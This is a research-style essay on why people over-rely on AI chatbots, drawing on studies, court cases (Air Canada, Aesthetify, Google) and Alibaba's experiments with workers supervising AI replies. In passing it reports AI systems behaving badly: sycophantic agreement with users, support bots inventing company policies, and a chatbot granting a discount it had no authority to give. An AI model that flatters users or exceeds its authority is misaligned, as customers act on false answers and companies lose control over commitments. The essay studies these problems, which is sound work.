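Length had a similar effect. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is not a reliable difference.

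*Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) tested four models and found that they were usually less certain when they gave longer responses. Those models are old, and their longer responses often repeated the question or wandered off topic, which a modern chatbot may not do. Still, readers have little reason to take length as a sign of knowledge.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its actual probability. They kept only the judgements in which the two matched, so that people saw "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. In these judgements, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy.

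Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, though, because most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who have another way to find the right one. A customer may be able to call the company, but a student working alone at night may have nobody to ask.

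### Shorter answers and constant doubt

Kim and colleagues tested how people respond to an AI's expressions of doubt in a 2024 experiment with medical questions. According to Welzel and Vincent, people were less likely to accept wrong answers when the AI used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the phrasing.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, varied the length of answers from a chatbot that taught science and technology subjects, and how much doubt those answers expressed. Learners with a less wordy version were better at detecting errors in its logic, but they did not consult other resources more often. These results are consistent because readers can find a logical error in the text itself, more easily when there is less to follow, but usually need an outside source to expose a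 false fact. Brevity might therefore help a student with a faulty proof more than a customer with a false refund rule, which can be short, clear and logical.

Another version expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible and that learners need a reason to keep working on a problem when they stop using the chatbot. A student who distrusts an explanation and closes the window avoids an error but doesn't learn the method. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups of learners could account for some of the results.

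### Warmth, and web search within reach

A friendly manner might also discourage checking. Yazan and colleagues built a neutral and a warm chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and randomly assigned each participant to one of them. The warm chatbot's answers were the neutral ones rewritten, with the opening "Amazing question!", some emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. The answer appeared automatically with each multiple-choice question, and a button below it opened Google's search results. Participants could also use any other website or chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

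Many people did not use the search option. Sixty-three participants opened no ordinary web pages for any of the six questions, while 82 opened them for all six. Only 13% never consulted a source, if a further message to the same chatbot counts as one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open ordinary web pages and more likely to send further questions to the chatbot that had given the answer.

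People were about as likely to open other pages to check the chatbot's right answers as its wrong ones, with no detectable difference. Their checks were therefore no better targeted at errors than the random checks in the example above.

People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were not more accurate either. Yazan and colleagues suggest that many participants settled for a single page that agreed with the chatbot. But the researchers also chose questions on which web pages conflict. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but several sources name Asian elephants, the subject of a 2006 study that became more famous. A search may work much better for a refund rule that appears on one official page.

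Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. However, they did no better on the questions where they consulted those tools more than usual, so the tools may not explain their higher accuracy.

Everyone in the experiment could search, so the results show that overreliance persists even when searching is easy, but not how much search reduces it. Kim and colleagues' medical experiment provides partial evidence on the effect of search. Web search reduced blind agreement and raised accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

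Participants with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of accepting its wrong answers. At that rate, someone who would accept 35% of the neutral chatbot's errors would accept about 53% of the warm one's. The effect is large, but the evidence for it is weak, since a difference this large would turn up by chance about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect. Warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, although that result fell just short of statistical significance. People with the warm chatbot were also not significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The simplest explanation is that warmth makes people a little more agreeable in general.

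Yazan and colleagues think the influence was subconscious, since only seven participants mentioned warmth when they explained their decisions, and four of those held it against the chatbot. The difference in warmth between the two versions was modest, and participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm, rating it 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they had to install the browser extension, and those who stayed may not be typical.

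Earlier findings on warmth were mixed. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though it gave worse advice, and another in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot.

### Agreement with the user

Warmth is different from sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them whether or not they are right. If a customer mistakenly writes, "I can claim the discount after my trip, right?", a warm chatbot can still correct them instead of agreeing as a sycophantic one would.

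When an answer agrees with the user, the user loses a common reason to check it. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which people failed to fact-check results that matched what they already believed. In their own experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers about it. These findings make it plausible that sycophancy reduces checking, but they don't measure by how much, because none of the research varied how far the chatbot agreed with the user.

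A sycophantic AI that knew a person's first answer would rarely disagree with it, so people could keep every mistake they started with. Experiments that look only at cases where the AI's advice differs from the first answer would miss this problem.

### What developers ask of their models

The main developers have written rules against some of these habits. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks them not to be sycophantic or encourage heavy reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

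This rule mainly concerns which tasks people hand over to an AI, and it does less to stop them from accepting wrong answers. A traveller could be happy, on reflection, to ask a chatbot about fares and still act on a false reply. To prevent that, it matters more that the AI is honest about its uncertainty. Anthropic holds Claude to high standards of honesty, but it also rejects "hedge-everything" help and regards excessive caution as a real drawback.

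OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The headings of the February 2025 version, listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include the rule "Don't be sycophantic" and the guideline "Express uncertainty". The Decoder reported that OpenAI wants its models to act as "a firm sounding board" and not just hand out praise.

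Companies that build on Claude can give it a persona and change or restrict its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, so the assistant a shop's customers use may sound quite different from the one the constitution describes.

The rules are also aims, and models can fall short of them. Anthropic accepts that Claude won't always behave as the constitution describes and promises to be open about the differences. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported early results on how closely the company's models followed the 2025 version. Even if models followed the rules perfectly, users might not catch more errors. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, well-matched expressions of doubt improved people's judgement of the answers but not their own choices, so a full test has to include both the model and the people who read its answers.

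In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that uses Socratic-style questions to lead students towards a solution. Anthropic and Google introduced similar learning modes the same year. A student who writes that three quarters of 60 is 40 might have to explain how they got there. That explanation could help the student notice the mistake or the chatbot detect it. But if the chatbot's method is wrong, its questions will lead the student towards a wrong answer.

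Students can also get around a learning mode's questions by rephrasing a request or asking more directly for the answer. This isn't always bad for learning, because a student who already knows the method may only want to confirm a result. But it means the mode does least for students who just want to finish the exercise.

### When doubt costs more than it saves

More doubt does not always help people judge a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was too difficult for it were better at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so doubt was justified unusually often. When a chatbot is right 98% of the time, users could mistakenly reject 49 right answers for every error they could catch.

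Suppose that such a chatbot starts to hedge on every reply, and that customers then reject an extra 30% of its wrong answers and an extra 5% of its right ones. Per 100 answers, hedging stops customers from acting on 0.6 wrong answers but leads them to reject 4.9 right ones. It is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong answer is more than eight times as bad as rejecting a right one. An unnecessary call to the airline would have been a small inconvenience for Moffatt compared with acting on the wrong answer, but the hedge is a nuisance for someone who asks which colours a jacket comes in.

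Similarly, Welzel and Vincent note that interface steps that make people think before they accept an answer can reduce overreliance but often make a system less pleasant to use. Hedging only the answers the model is unsure about has less of a downside. In the calibration example, only 10 of the 86 right answers carried a hedge, so the other 76 were at no extra risk of rejection. That advantage depends on the model's confidence still separating right answers from wrong ones once errors become rare, and a company would have to test this on its own customers' questions.

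## Customers who rely on a company's chatbot

A customer who doubts a company's chatbot usually has to ask the same company whether the chatbot is right. Unlike a historical fact, Air Canada's refund rule has no independent sources. The airline sets the rule, and any other website that describes it is repeating what the airline said, perhaps from an old version.

Customers can check some chatbot answers more easily than others. A fare condition normally appears on a public page, but the reason for a locked account is recorded in systems that only staff can open, and customers can't check a promise to waive a fee until the company keeps or breaks it. A legal analysis on Mondaq contrasts a public chatbot that looks up office hours with one inside a customer's account that addresses the customer by name and gives a payment deadline. Customers have more reason to believe the second chatbot, even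 though they have fewer ways to check what it tells them.

These errors also tend to surface late. If a chatbot gives a customer a false refund rule, it causes no trouble until the customer files a claim, after the money has been spent. Customers who never file a claim don't discover the error, so they don't learn how far to trust the chatbot's next answer.

### Two errors that looked like good answers

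Moffatt applied for the bereavement refund six days after the chat with Air Canada's chatbot, well within the 90 days the chatbot had mentioned. By then Moffatt had bought both tickets. It took until February 2023 for an employee to recognise the mistake Moffatt had found. The employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

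The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

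Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page. Air Canada relied on its contract terms too, but never submitted the relevant ones, so the decision doesn't settle whether a well-written term could protect a company. The award, made fifteen months after the chat, was 812.02 Canadian dollars including interest and fees.

Customers of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had even less information to judge by when its support bot invented a one-device rule. Users had found that switching between devices logged them out. One wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam" that described the rule as "a core security feature", according to eWeek. Fortune reported that the email did not come from a human.

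The logouts were real, and the invented policy seemed to explain them. A suspicious customer who logged in on a second device to test the policy would have seen what looked like confirmation. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes the correction by co-founder Michael Truell, who wrote that Cursor had changed its session security and was investigating whether the change had caused problems. The chatbot may therefore have told a customer who reported a bug that it was company policy.

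Some users cancelled their subscriptions. But many people had the same problem and discussed it publicly, so Truell learned of the mistake within days, while the one in Moffatt's case went unrecognised for almost three months. If an error affected only one customer's account, there would be no other customers to expose it.

### What researchers have measured

Neither case shows how often customers accept a company's false answers, and there is no good estimate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a June 2026 paper by Simon Blanchard, Aaron Garvey and Laura O'Laughlin, reviews 18 studies for evidence on chatbots that speak for an organisation. It includes no experiment of its own, so it gives no acceptance rate for company chatbots.

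The review distinguishes between doubting a false answer, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined checking and only two examined doubt. If a customer acts on a false refund rule, we can't tell from a study of reliance alone whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't bother to check, or checked and found nothing. A more visible warning might help customers who never doubted the rule, but those who checked and found nothing would need a better source.

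Few of the studies resemble customer service. In one that comes close, Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose cars using either a traditional search engine or a search tool based on a language model, which sometimes gave false product information. People found the language model tool more satisfying to use, even when their decisions were less accurate. A company that judges its chatbot by satisfaction scores could therefore fail to notice that customers are making worse decisions.

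Liu and colleagues planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's replies while 77 people used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who overrelied the most tended to copy whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task. Some people noticed that a false statement seemed odd but accepted it anyway.

An accurate chatbot can also leave people with a wrong answer. Bean and colleagues tested 1,298 members of the public on ten medical scenarios. The language models, which are now old, identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Similarly, a traveller who leaves out a detail about their ticket could get a rule that is true but doesn't apply to them.

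The review found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to add, work. In a randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Telling people where an AI system tends to fail worked better in a study of three other tasks. A shop might therefore help customers more by telling them that its chatbot often gets refunds on sale items wrong than by giving a general warning. But companies have a reason to avoid such specific warnings, since they also advertise their chatbots as reliable.

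None of the studies tested whether people are more careful with some subjects than others, such as prices or medical advice. The review also finds no evidence that a company's chatbot makes customers less careful than its website or other sources would, and customers presumably also believe employees who give wrong answers.

### Courts on whether customers should check

Companies have defended themselves by arguing that people know AI makes mistakes. Two German courts rejected versions of this argument in May 2026.

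In the first case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. A website visitor had asked its chatbot whether the two directors, known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two more questions, it gave the directors specialist titles that do not exist. Both men work as doctors, but neither has completed specialist training.

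Aesthetify said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions, which contained no false claims about the directors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible anyway. Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and that their answers always need checking. The judges saw no basis for assuming this and wrote that many consumers particularly trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have chosen to use a chatbot if customers generally distrusted such answers.

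The judges cited no study for this view of consumers, and their last point is weak, because a company might install a chatbot that customers distrust to save money. They also left open whether a company is liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. Aesthetify could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the ruling as not final in June.

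The second case, LG München I (2026), concerned Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. They had falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. Google argued that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court said this might be true but made no difference, because a publisher is normally liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. Courts already apply this rule to newspapers whose readers see only the front page. The judges also noted that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

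This argument is stronger than the one from Hamm because it holds even if most users are sceptical. But the ruling protected the publishers described in the summary, not customers who had relied on it. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

German courts don't all agree on whether companies are liable for AI answers. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* counts rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg among those moving towards liability. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin decision of 1 June in which the judges refused to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own commercial statements, reasoning that users understand the summaries to come from other people's websites. This reasoning would be a poor defence for an airline, since a customer who asks its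 chatbot about fares expects the airline's own rules.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States as of June. A 2025 California law prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence of comparative fault, so it could argue that the customer was partly to blame. For England, Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) expects courts to apply existing rules on negligence and misrepresentation, but says it is unsettled how much supervision is reasonable and which disclaimers will work.

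A chatbot's promise raises a different legal question from a false description. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a chatbot that gave a customer a discount code without authority. The website rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and put the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. If the dispute had gone to court, the outcome could have depended on apparent authority, meaning whether the business had led customers to believe that the chatbot could make such an offer.

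### How liability shifts the cost of checking

Customers may reasonably not check a chatbot's answers even when checking would be worthwhile for the company. A company that has to compensate customers for false answers has more reason to check the answers itself, but the effect is limited because most people won't sue over a small sum.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 customers a false rule that costs each of them £50, or £50,000 in total. A £5,000 review would have prevented this. If only 20 customers claim their money back, the company pays £1,000, so it saves money by skipping the review unless complaints and lost business cost it at least another £4,000. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing a few hundred dollars, and many people in the same position would have given up.

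Lawsuits by consumer associations can close part of this gap. The association that sued Aesthetify could do so without a customer who had lost money. The court ordered the company to stop making the false claims and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. With fines that high possible, preventing even one repeated error could justify a thorough review.

The review doesn't require an employee to read every answer. After the association complained, Aesthetify switched its chatbot off, then instructed it to respond neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist and added a filter that blocks the word in its replies. The judges took the ease of this repair as evidence that the company could have prevented the error before launch. However, the filter would presumably also block true answers about the current or former Aesthetify doctors who, according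 to the company's advertising, did hold specialist titles.

Companies can also insure themselves against claims over an AI product's poor performance. PYMNTS reports that Lloyd's of London launched such cover in May 2025 through a startup called Armilla. Insurance could encourage checking if well-tested chatbots cost less to insure, but would discourage it if every company paid the same premium.

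A disclaimer is cheaper than any of these measures, but it may not protect the company in court. According to the analysis on Mondaq, a general warning offers less protection if the company puts the chatbot in its official app, gives it access to customers' accounts, lets it answer without caveats and makes staff hard to reach.

### Why surveys show distrust

In a YouGov survey for the software company Pega, reported in ITPro's *Your customers aren’t keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced*, 68% of respondents lacked confidence in how businesses use generative AI with them. Half said that service from AI alone rarely or never worked, and just 2% wanted to deal only with chatbots.

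In another survey, by Gladly and Wakefield Research, 88% of customers said that AI had resolved their issue, either alone or with a person's help, but only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company. The 88% includes conversations that a person finished, so it doesn't contradict the poor results that Pega reported for AI alone. Pega and Gladly both sell customer-service software and have an interest in their surveys' results.

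Yazan and colleagues observed how people treated a chatbot's answers, which neither survey did, but their chatbot answered general knowledge questions and did not represent a company. Most participants checked at least one answer, but even those with little trust in chatbots tended to compare other sources with the chatbot's answer, which they had seen first.

People can dislike chatbots and still believe them, because most complaints in these surveys aren't about false answers. Gladly's report attributes lost trust to AI that goes in circles, blocks access to a person or makes people repeat themselves. Customers who get no help from a chatbot look for it elsewhere, but those who get a clear, false answer think the problem is solved and stop looking. Surveys of resolved problems can therefore count overreliance as good service. Moffatt, for example, could honestly have told a pollster on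 the day of the chat that the chatbot had resolved the issue.

### When customers cannot reach a person

Accepting an answer unchecked becomes more sensible as employees become harder to reach. The earlier customer stands to lose £50, values their time at £15 an hour and would find 70% of errors by checking. If the only way to check is to wait 40 minutes in a telephone queue, checking costs £10 of their time and is worthwhile only if the answer has at least a 29% chance of being wrong.

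A customer may also lose a legal right even if the chatbot gives no false information. A bank's chatbot may reply politely to "I dispute this transaction" without the message ever reaching the disputes team. Under US rules, a bank must investigate an error in an electronic transfer once it receives a valid notice, which can be oral. A formal credit card billing dispute generally requires a written notice that reaches a designated address within 60 days of the first statement showing the error. A customer who thinks the chatbot has opened a dispute could miss that deadline.

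In a June 2023 paper, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed inaccurate answers, failure to recognise disputes and poor access to timely human help among the risks of chatbots in finance. It said the paper did not create any obligations.

Some laws give customers the right to speak to a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which EU countries had to apply from June 2026, covers financial services sold at a distance. If the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool, customers can ask for a person before they sign a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 is broader, covering large companies and providers of basic services such as energy. It bars them from relying on automated service alone and lets customers ask for a person. Companies had a year to adapt. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from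 2025, would let customers ask for a transfer to a human agent based in the US.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system. Such a notice might have made Cursor's customers more suspicious of "Sam". But the Act does not give customers a general right to speak to an employee.

A right to speak to a person mainly helps customers who already suspect that something is wrong, because those who believe a chatbot's false answer have no reason to ask for one. Moffatt, for example, telephoned Air Canada on the day of the chat, but the call did not expose the mistake.

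### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that cut human service and then restored some of it. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats, the work of 700 full-time agents, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Repeat enquiries may have fallen because the answers were good, but customers also don't come back when they give up, or when they believe a false answer that hasn't yet caused them a problem.

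In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting agents again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and later that year it estimated that the system was doing the work of 853 agents.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union objected that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. The bank had misjudged how much work was left for people, which is a different problem from customers accepting false answers. Klarna's complaint about quality is closer to that problem, but the company did not say how many of the assistant's answers were wrong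 or how many of the wrong answers customers believed.

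## Service workers who approve or supervise AI replies

A service worker is better placed than a customer to notice that an AI system has a refund rule wrong, because the worker can open the customer's order and look up the company's procedures. Whether the worker checks them may depend on how the company divides the job. Either the AI system drafts a reply and the worker decides whether to send it, or it talks to the customer while the worker supervises.

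The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested both arrangements in 2024 on its shopping platform Taobao. They differ at each step:

| | The AI system drafts | The AI system talks to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes | The worker sees a suggested reply | The AI system replies directly |
| What prompts the worker to act | Each new suggestion | An alert, or something the worker notices on a screen |
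| The worker's options | Send, edit or ignore the suggestion | Take over the chat or leave it alone |
| If the worker does nothing | The customer never sees the suggestion | The AI's reply stands |

The last row shows the most important difference. When a distracted worker ignores a wrong draft, the customer doesn't receive it, but a distracted supervisor lets a wrong reply stand.

### Drafts that workers could send with one click

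In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report on the drafting experiment, which ran for four weeks from 23 January 2024. It involved 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job, who handled about 2.56 million chats about refunds, exchanges and other problems with orders. Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random.

When a chat began, the assistant showed the worker two lines of text. One identified the problem, such as a question about the status of an exchange, and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The worker could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it. The worker handled the rest of the chat without the assistant.

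On an average day, workers used the assistant's suggestions in 28.7% of their chats. They sent suggestions unedited in 21.9% of chats and edited them in 7.0%. Among the workers, 18% never used the assistant and 6% used it in every chat.

Use rose over the four weeks because workers sent more suggestions unedited, while the share they edited stayed about the same. This could reflect growing overreliance, or it could reflect workers learning to use a good tool, as Ni and colleagues interpret it. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many of the additional unedited suggestions were wrong.

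The low rate of use also does not show that workers were checking carefully, because a worker who answers from habit without reading the suggestions rejects good and bad ones alike.

Giving workers access to the assistant raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.04 on a five-point scale. Ni and colleagues estimate that ratings would rise by 0.18 if workers went from never using it to always using it. However, about 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days, whether or not the worker had the assistant. Alibaba's procedures limit what workers can offer, and the assistant did not change those limits, so it could make a chat more pleasant without solving more problems.

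The unchanged retrial rate doesn't rule out overreliance. Suppose 2% of the suggestions were wrong and workers used them as often as correct ones, in 21.5% of all chats. Only 0.43% of chats would then contain an error that a worker had accepted. Even if each of those errors brought back a customer who would not otherwise have returned, the retrial rate would rise by 0.43 percentage points, about the size of the experiment's margin of error. A three-day window would also miss errors that surface late, like the one in Moffatt's case.

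Customers served by workers who used the assistant sent more short replies, such as "yes" and "okay", and fewer pictures. Ni and colleagues take this as a sign that customers had less work to do. But a photograph of a damaged item can also show that a diagnosis is wrong, so wrong diagnoses may be harder to catch when customers send fewer pictures.

### Why the best workers seemed to get worse

Ni and colleagues divided the workers into five groups by their customer ratings from before the experiment. Access to the assistant appeared to raise the lowest-rated group's ratings by 0.81 and lower the top-rated group's by 0.28. The top-rated group's retrial rate also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

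Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to disrupted workflow. Workers handled an average of 2.7 chats at once. When top performers used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly in the later stages, after the assistant's part was over. Most of the extra retrials came within ten minutes of the chat, which would fit customers feeling that the worker had left them waiting.

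They reject overreliance as the main explanation because the top group used suggestions in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest group. In a later survey, high performers were also more sceptical of the assistant. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who accepts few suggestions can still accept the wrong ones, and the decline comes from the chats in which top performers did use the assistant.

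Some of the decline may be regression to the mean rather than an effect of the assistant. Workers with unusually high ratings one month tend to score lower the next, even if their job stays the same, and those with unusually low ratings tend to improve. Comparing workers in the same group with and without the assistant would cancel this out. But the published regressions list no separate time trend for each group, and the estimates are close to the simple before-and-after changes among workers with the assistant. The lowest group's average rating rose by 0.80, and the top group's fell by 0.16.

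The size of the effects is another reason for doubt. The lowest group's estimate implies that using the assistant in every chat would raise ratings by more than two points out of five, which is a surprisingly large gain from two lines of text at the start of a conversation. The average effect across all workers does not have this problem because it depends only on the random assignment.

### Technical support, and what happened during outages

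Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a similar assistant at a large American software company, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant used a version of GPT-3 to suggest replies for workers answering small businesses' technical questions. The data cover 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom received the assistant, at different times. The rollout was mostly not randomised, so the researchers compared changes among workers who had the assistant with changes among those who did not yet have it.

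With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour. Neither the share of chats they resolved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the most skilled did slightly worse on measures of quality. A check gave no strong evidence that ordinary fluctuation explained the differences in productivity.

Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and this share rose over several months, as unedited use did at Alibaba. The most skilled workers increased their use as quickly as everyone else, although they gained little speed and lost some quality. *Generative AI at Work* therefore raises the possibility that they relied on the assistant too much. They may have accepted adequate suggestions when they could have written better replies, which is a different problem from accepting false suggestions.

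The assistant also saved the most time on problems that a worker had rarely handled, shortening those chats by about 15%, compared with 10% for the problems the worker knew best. This is good for productivity, but it means the assistant helps most where workers have the least experience to judge its replies.

Occasional technical failures, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, let the researchers see how workers managed without the assistant. During these failures, workers who had used it for about three months handled chats faster than they had before they first received it. If they had merely been copying suggestions, their chats should have gone back to the old length or become even longer. Workers who had used the assistant for only a month were hardly any faster than before.

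The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The researchers think workers learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded. This is some of the better evidence that people can learn from relying on an AI system at work.

However, the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, because they had no record of whether each one solved the customer's problem. The estimates are also imprecise, and the system may have failed at times when the questions were unusual. Most importantly, the failures left workers with no suggestions to check, so the results do not show whether workers who answer quickly without an AI system are good at noticing when it is wrong.

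### Whether workers used the wrong suggestions

Neither drafting study recorded which suggestions were wrong, so neither can show what share of wrong suggestions workers caught. Ni and colleagues came closest by comparing the problem named in each suggestion, such as a refund or a repair, with the category the worker chose at the end of the chat. Workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched their category and 19.1% of those that didn't.

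Workers ignored most suggestions, turning down about 81% of those that didn't match and 77% of those that did. Even if every mismatch were an error, the 81% would mostly reflect how often workers turned down suggestions in general, rather than vigilance about errors.

The comparison is also a poor test of accuracy. Almost a third of the suggestions fitted none of the five main categories. The researchers counted generic suggestions, such as "How may I help you?", as mismatches unless they appeared during the customer's first contact, although such suggestions are not necessarily wrong. Conversely, a worker who accepted a false diagnosis might record it as the customer's problem, and the error would then count as a match. A suggestion could also be right that the customer wants a refund but wrong about the refund rule.

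Workers took six to eight seconds on average to use or reject a suggestion. That is enough to read two lines and compare them with the customer's message, but probably not to look up an order or a policy. A check this quick may be sensible for routine openings, but it would be a weak safeguard if the assistant started to state prices or deadlines.

### When the AI system talks and the worker supervises

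From 15 to 31 August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment in which it randomly chose 302 of 647 workers to supervise an AI system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, using data on the workers and 680,676 chats, including two weeks of chats from before Alibaba introduced the system.

Software first picked out the standard problems that the AI system might be able to solve alone, which were less than 10% of all chats. The system then answered those customers while the assigned worker could watch on a separate screen. The same worker also handled other customers from start to finish.

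Two algorithms monitored the AI system's chats, one for signs that the customer was frustrated and the other for requests beyond the system's abilities. If either detected a problem, the worker had to take over and finish the chat. Workers could also take over without an alert.

On the standard problems, workers with the AI system had chats about 15% shorter than workers without it, but their customers' ratings were 0.41 lower. Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, this comparison is fairly reliable. The main analysis found no significant change in the retrial rate, now measured over seven days. But a more detailed analysis by hour found an increase of 2.5 percentage points, so we can't conclude that the system solved problems just as well.

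Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 chats that the AI system had started with similar chats that people had handled alone:

| Who or what started the takeover | Share of chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 44.1% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional alert | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6.0 points higher | 0.93 lower |
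| The worker | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points lower, borderline significant | 0.52 lower |
| No takeover | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No significant change | 0.86 lower |

(Wang and colleagues estimated the logarithm of each chat's duration and read the results directly as percentages. Converting them properly gives the somewhat different figures in the table.)

Workers took over about two thirds of the chats, and the algorithms prompted four in five of those takeovers. When the AI system couldn't handle a request, workers generally rescued the chat, but this took extra time. They were much less successful after an alert that the customer was upset.

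### Why late takeovers went badly

Emotional alerts tended to come late, after the customer had put up with a series of unhelpful replies. Wang and colleagues' averages imply that the customer and the AI system had about seven exchanges before an emotional alert, compared with about three before a technical alert and three or four before a worker stepped in unprompted.

Workers also did less after these late takeovers. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover, and replied a little more slowly. They were also less likely to ask useful questions, offer specific solutions or take the initiative, according to a language model's ratings of their messages. They showed about as much empathy as in other chats.

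Wang and colleagues explain this with learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated experience that effort makes no difference. A worker who expects a furious customer to leave one star regardless has little reason to work hard on the chat. If the worker steps in sooner, the customer may still be willing to answer questions and accept a solution, so the effort seems worthwhile.

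The explanation is plausible, but workers in the study were not asked what they were thinking. A worker who takes over late also has a longer conversation to read, perhaps while two other customers are waiting. Some angry customers may leave before the worker can send more messages. The difference in effort is also modest, about one message in ten, so it may explain only part of the damage.

Timing can't fully explain the different results, either. Workers took over similarly early whether they were responding to a technical alert or stepping in unprompted, but ratings held up after technical alerts and fell by half a point after unprompted takeovers. Wang and colleagues read the chats and judged that workers stepped in over both technical and emotional problems, so some of those customers may already have been annoyed.

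### What the matching cannot settle

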